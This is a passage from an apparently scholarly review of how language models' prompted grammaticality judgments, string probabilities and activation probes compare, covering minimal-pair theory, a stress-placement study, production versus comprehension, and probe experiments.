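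Atkinson and colleagues then measured which parts of the added training mattered for choosing and which for reporting. The two sets of importance scores had an average similarity of 0.34 in models that reported accurately and 0.08 in models that did not. The two groups' similarity scores overlap too much to classify a single model reliably, and the preferences were far simpler than a grammar. The same approach could still test the grammar results without relying on correlations between scores. Researchers could measure how much each part of a model affects the string probabilities of a minimal pair and how much it affects the model's answer about that pair, then check whether the same parts matter for both.

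## Whether string probability is the right standard

Measuring internal consistency means checking a model's answers against its string probabilities, so a mismatch counts against the answers. Hu and Levy used this standard because training shapes the probabilities directly, while an answer also depends on how well the model handles the question. But a string probability estimates how likely a text is to occur, which depends on more than grammar. If the probabilities are an imperfect measure of grammar too, they cause some of the disagreement.

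### What goes into a sentence's probability

Hu, Wilcox and colleagues start from how text comes about. They assume a writer who has a message to convey and puts it into words, usually following the rules of grammar but sometimes making a mistake. A model that predicts such text well will give each sentence a probability that depends on both the message and the grammar. Here is a simplified version of the analysis, in which each sentence expresses one message and mistakes are equally likely for every message:

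log P(S₁) = log P(m₁) + log P(correct) + log P(S₁ | m₁, correct)

log P(S₂) = log P(m₂) + log P(error) + log P(S₂ | m₂, error)

S₁ is a grammatical sentence with the message m₁, and S₂ is an ungrammatical one with the message m₂. The last term in each line is the probability that the writer picks that exact sentence from all the grammatical ways to express m₁, or all the ungrammatical ways to express m₂.

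A sentence's message can easily affect its probability more than its grammar does. "The key to the cabinets are on the table" breaks a rule, but people often say where a key is, and they often make this mistake. A sentence that starts "The key to the cabinets was so thoroughly rusted" and goes on to explain that nobody could get it into the keyhole is correct, but hardly anyone will ever need to say it. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (Wang, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) cites a calculation that GPT-2 gives one of these sentences 146 trillion times the probability of the other. The paper names the correct sentence as the more probable one, but this must be a slip, because it uses the figure to show that models can give an ungrammatical sentence the higher probability. The ratio is a difference of about 33 in natural log probability, whereas if writers get the grammar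 right 99 times in 100, log P(correct) and log P(error) differ by only 4.6.

The two sentences of a minimal pair express the same message, so log P(m) cancels in the direct score:

ΔDirect = log [P(correct) / P(error)] + log [P(S₁ | m, correct) / P(S₂ | m, error)]

This is the theoretical case for minimal pairs, and it leads to three predictions, which Hu, Wilcox and colleagues confirmed with 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs:

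- The probabilities of the two sentences in a pair correlate, because the sentences share a message.
- The difference between their log probabilities correlates with the difference in how acceptable people find them.
- Probability separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences poorly when they are not in pairs, because messages differ so much in probability.

When Wang and colleagues tested six base models on BLiMP, the grammatical sentence in each pair had the higher log probability per token 75% to 80% of the time. When they instead compared a random grammatical sentence with a random ungrammatical one from the same collection, this fell to 58% to 62%. Leivada and colleagues' search for a surprisal threshold was therefore likely to fail even for a model with perfect grammar, and nobody can check a model's answer about a single sentence against that sentence's probability.

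The analysis also shows that minimal pairs fall short when the two sentences differ in meaning, because the probability of the message then doesn't cancel out. For example, "No students have ever lived here" and "Most students have ever lived here" mean different things, and Marvin and Linzen's model scored below chance on pairs like this one.

Even when the probability of the message cancels, the remaining terms describe how people write. If most writers make a certain "mistake", P(error) is larger than P(correct) for that construction, so a perfect model of their writing would give the wrong sentence a higher probability, as models do with the Ukrainian vocative.

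The size of the direct score also depends on more than grammaticality. "To whom did you speak?" is grammatical, but most people would say "Who did you speak to?", so its probability is low even though it breaks no rule. Pearson's r uses the sizes of the scores, so this variation can lower the correlation with a model's answers even if every answer is right.

### Stress placement in 17 models

Prompts can also be the better measure. In *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*, the linguist Robert Pasternak tested whether models understand how stress changes meaning. Suppose Mary gave her teacher and her friend one book each, and gave nothing to anyone else. Then "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK" is true because her teacher got nothing else, but "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book" is false because her friend got one too.

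Pasternak wrote 282 pairs of sentences that differ only in which word carries the stress. The pairs cover six uses of stress, including stress in answers to questions and in sentences with "only", "too" or "usually". Both sentences in a pair are good English, and a short context determines which one is right. After "Who did Phil give a book to?", for example, the stress belongs on "senator" in "Phil gave a book to the senator". He marked stress in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics, which gave 2,256 test pairs. He tested 17 instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5, with 600 million to 35 billion parameters.

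He tested each model with three methods. The first compared the log probabilities of the two sentences given the context. The second was a forced-choice prompt that showed both sentences, once in each order, and he added up the log probabilities over the two orders. The third used yes/no prompts and a score like Song and colleagues', which a constant preference for "Yes" can't affect.

String probabilities beat chance in all 17 models, and in the smaller ones they also beat both kinds of prompt. Forced choice became more accurate in larger models. It was significantly more accurate than string probabilities in five of the 34 combinations of model and prompt wording, by a wide margin in the four that involved Gemma 4 models. The three best results came from forced choice: 95.3% and 91.7% for the two wordings with the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, and 91.3% for the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5.

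Some pairs contained a clue besides the context, because stress on a noun is usually more natural than stress on a word like "the". When Pasternak removed the contexts, the larger models still scored slightly above chance. They did much better with the contexts, so they weren't relying mainly on such clues.

He suspects that probabilities did worse because models rarely put a word in bold or capitals unless the text before it has already done so. But both sentences in a pair contain the marking, so if it lowered their probabilities equally, the comparison would not change. The marking can only cause errors if its effect also depends on which word is marked, for example because writers put some words in bold more often than others.

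Pasternak tested his explanation by making the marking even stranger. He generated ten random strings of symbols and put one before the stressed word and its mirror image after it, as in "Lucy only @;#swam#;@ yesterday". Accuracy generally fell, but every model's string probabilities still beat chance, so the models had learned something about stress beyond the usual ways of marking it. Forced choice lost less accuracy than the probabilities did, even after he controlled for accuracy with the normal markings, and it now beat the probabilities in 12 of the 34 combinations.

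This is good evidence that forced choice works better on unusual text, at least for models large enough to answer the prompt. But it covers only one phenomenon, and one person wrote the pairs. Pasternak suggests trying other text that models are unlikely to write, such as nonsensical but grammatical sentences, false statements and non-standard dialects.

### Production and comprehension

Song and colleagues found no evidence that models draw on their own probabilities when they answer questions about grammaticality. One could conclude that the answers only reflect facts a model has learned about English, as it learns facts about any other subject, and that its probabilities are the real measure of its competence. Pasternak suggests instead that a language model may use different knowledge to interpret input and to generate output. In a prompt, the tested sentence is part of the input, while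 a string probability measures how likely the model is to produce the sentence as output. On this view, prompts test something like comprehension, probabilities test something like production, and a full account of the model needs both.

People understand many expressions that they never use, so the comparison is natural. Pasternak acknowledges that it is looser for a language model. To compute the probability of a sentence's last word, the model must process all the words before it, so string probability also depends on comprehension. The answer "A" or "B" is also output. His results fit the idea of two kinds of knowledge, but they also fit the simpler explanation that a forced-choice prompt specifies what to compare, so odd formatting interferes less. He reports each method's accuracy, but not how often the methods agreed on the same pair.

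*Production and Perception in LLMs*, by a group at Charles University in Prague, provides more direct evidence that a model's probabilities depend on its role. The group asked the base version of Llama 3.1 8B to write poems about 1,089 animals and pairs of animals, and recorded the probability of each token. To see how the request affected these probabilities, they recomputed them after a differently worded request for a poem, and again after a prompt that presented the poem and asked for a rating. They did not collect the ratings.

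The group tested four versions of the writing request and three of the rating request on five models. Token probabilities changed by 0.028 to 0.040 on average when the model was asked to rate the poem rather than write it, and by at most 0.024 when only the wording of the writing request changed. The average change was about 1.8 times as large for the rating requests, and the ratio was between 1.5 and 2.1 in all five models. The difference was greatest at the start of the poem and shrank as more of the poem came before each token.

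The effect is consistent but small. In Llama, the probabilities under the writing and rating requests still correlated at 0.97 to 0.98, compared with about 0.99 between two writing requests. The group says it is unclear how much such a difference means. The experiment also compares two sets of probabilities for the same text and involves neither answers nor grammar, so it can't explain correlations as low as 0.2 between answers and string probabilities. It does show that a string probability depends on the text before the sentence as well as on the model and the sentence, so anyone who uses it as a standard has to choose that text.

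### Measuring grammaticality from internal states

Researchers can also look for grammaticality in a model's activations. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier that they train on the activations. Wang and colleagues' probe uses the activations h at the last token of a sentence:

P(grammatical) = σ(w · h + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and the function σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1.

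Wang and colleagues trained the probe on 50,000 sentences from newspaper articles and books, along with damaged copies of most of them, made by inserting random words, deleting words or shuffling five neighbouring words. The probe learned to tell the originals from the damaged copies without any labels from linguists. Some damaged sentences may have been acceptable by accident, but Claude Opus 4.6 accepted only about 6% of the 5,000 it judged.

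They tested the probe on six base models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. On BLiMP pairs, it was right 80% to 88% of the time, compared with 75% to 80% for string probabilities. Its advantage was larger on single sentences. The probe scored a random grammatical sentence higher than a random ungrammatical one 71% to 79% of the time, compared with 58% to 62% for string probabilities. The next table gives the accuracy on pairs for some areas of grammar, averaged over the six models.

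| Area of grammar | String probability | Probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Words like "ever" that need a suitable context | 70% | 88% |
| Argument structure (which nouns a verb can combine with) | 70% | 83% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 83% | 93% |
| Island effects | 69% | 76% |
| Agreement of words like "himself" | 99% | 95% |
| Ellipsis | 85% | 75% |

The probe's lead on pairs is probably a little exaggerated, because Wang and colleagues used log probability per token. Ide and colleagues found this measure two to three points less accurate on BLiMP than summed log probability. Correcting for the difference would leave most of the lead in place, except for one OLMo model, whose probe was barely ahead.

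The probe did much worse than string probability at telling plausible sentences, such as "The actor won the award", from implausible ones, such as "The actor won the battle". A measure of grammar should do badly on this test, because both sentences are grammatical. The probe also worked in other languages, although it was trained only on English. On single Swedish sentences, for example, the probe for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 ranked a random good sentence above a random bad one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for string probability.

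Rank correlations between the probe's scores and string probabilities ranged from 0.09 to 0.47, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the probe measures something other than probability. But these correlations are for single sentences. The analysis by Hu, Wilcox and colleagues implies that the probability of a single sentence depends heavily on its message, so it should correlate weakly with any good measure of grammar. A better comparison with the direct score would use the difference between the probe's scores for the two sentences in a pair.

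Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, used an even simpler probe to test more directly whether a probe depends on probability. They subtracted the average activations of ungrammatical sentences from those of grammatical ones, then classified a new sentence by whether its activations pointed in the resulting direction. They applied this to 25 base models with 14 million to 14 billion parameters.

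To separate grammar from probability, one study built its probe from the least probable grammatical sentences and the most probable ungrammatical ones. If the probe were detecting high probability, it would learn to label improbable sentences as grammatical and do badly on ordinary test sentences. Its accuracy hardly fell, with an average change of between −3.2 and +6.1 percentage points, depending on the model. This is the strongest evidence so far that models encode grammaticality separately from probability.

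The probe was up to 13.4 points less accurate than string probability at choosing between the sentences in BLiMP pairs in small models, and up to 6.9 points more accurate in larger ones. Probes for one grammatical construction worked on another in about 56% of cases, but they also picked up other properties, such as plausibility or truth, in about 11%, so they did not measure grammar alone.

Li and Kim conclude that some grammatical information in a model's activations may never reach its probabilities, so probabilities alone may underestimate what a model has learned. Hu and Levy argued that prompts may underestimate it too. But a probe only shows that a researcher can extract the information, and the model may make little use of it. Neither study tested this by changing the activations to see whether the model's text or answers would change.

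Only one of the two probe studies includes prompted answers. Wang and colleagues gave the six models prompts with worked examples and a yes/no question, and the probe was more accurate than the answers for every model on every test set. This was a weak test of prompting, because base models are bad at answering questions and the two smallest scored near chance on BLiMP. The study also compared only accuracy, and nobody has yet reported whether a model's answers agree more with a probe than with its probabilities on the same pairs.

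### What low agreement can mean

Suppose a model has a single internal sense of how much better one sentence in a pair is than the other, and call it G. Its direct scores D and prompted scores M both reflect G, but each is also subject to other influences, which are unrelated to each other. Then

r(D, M) = r(D, G) × r(M, G)

Treating probability as the standard assumes that r(D, G) is 1, so a correlation of 0.25 between answers and probabilities would mean that the answers are a poor measure of G. But the correlation would also be 0.25 if both measures had a correlation of 0.5 with G, or if the answers were a very good measure, at 0.9, and the probabilities a poor one, at 0.28.

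A third measure could, and a probe is the obvious candidate. If P is the probe's score for the same pairs, and the influences on all three measures are unrelated, then

r(D, G)² = r(D, M) × r(D, P) / r(M, P)

If the values were, for example, 0.2 for answers and probabilities, 0.3 for probabilities and probe, and 0.6 for answers and probe, the formula would give 0.32 for the probabilities. The corresponding formula for the answers would give 0.63, so the answers would be the better measure. The assumption of unrelated influences is strong, because rare words, for example, could affect all three measures. Still, researchers could run this test on any instruction-tuned open-weight model that is large enough to answer consistently.

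If Pasternak is right, a model may have no single G. It could have one set of preferences when it produces sentences and another when it interprets them. A low correlation would then be a real property of the model, and better prompts would not remove it.

The pairs on which the two methods disagree can help distinguish these explanations. Disagreements that cluster where common usage departs from standard grammar, or where the two sentences differ in meaning, point to a problem with the probabilities. If the answers change when the sentences swap places, the prompt is the likelier cause. Disagreements that remain after researchers exclude both kinds of pair would be the best evidence that a model's answers and its probabilities draw on different knowledge.
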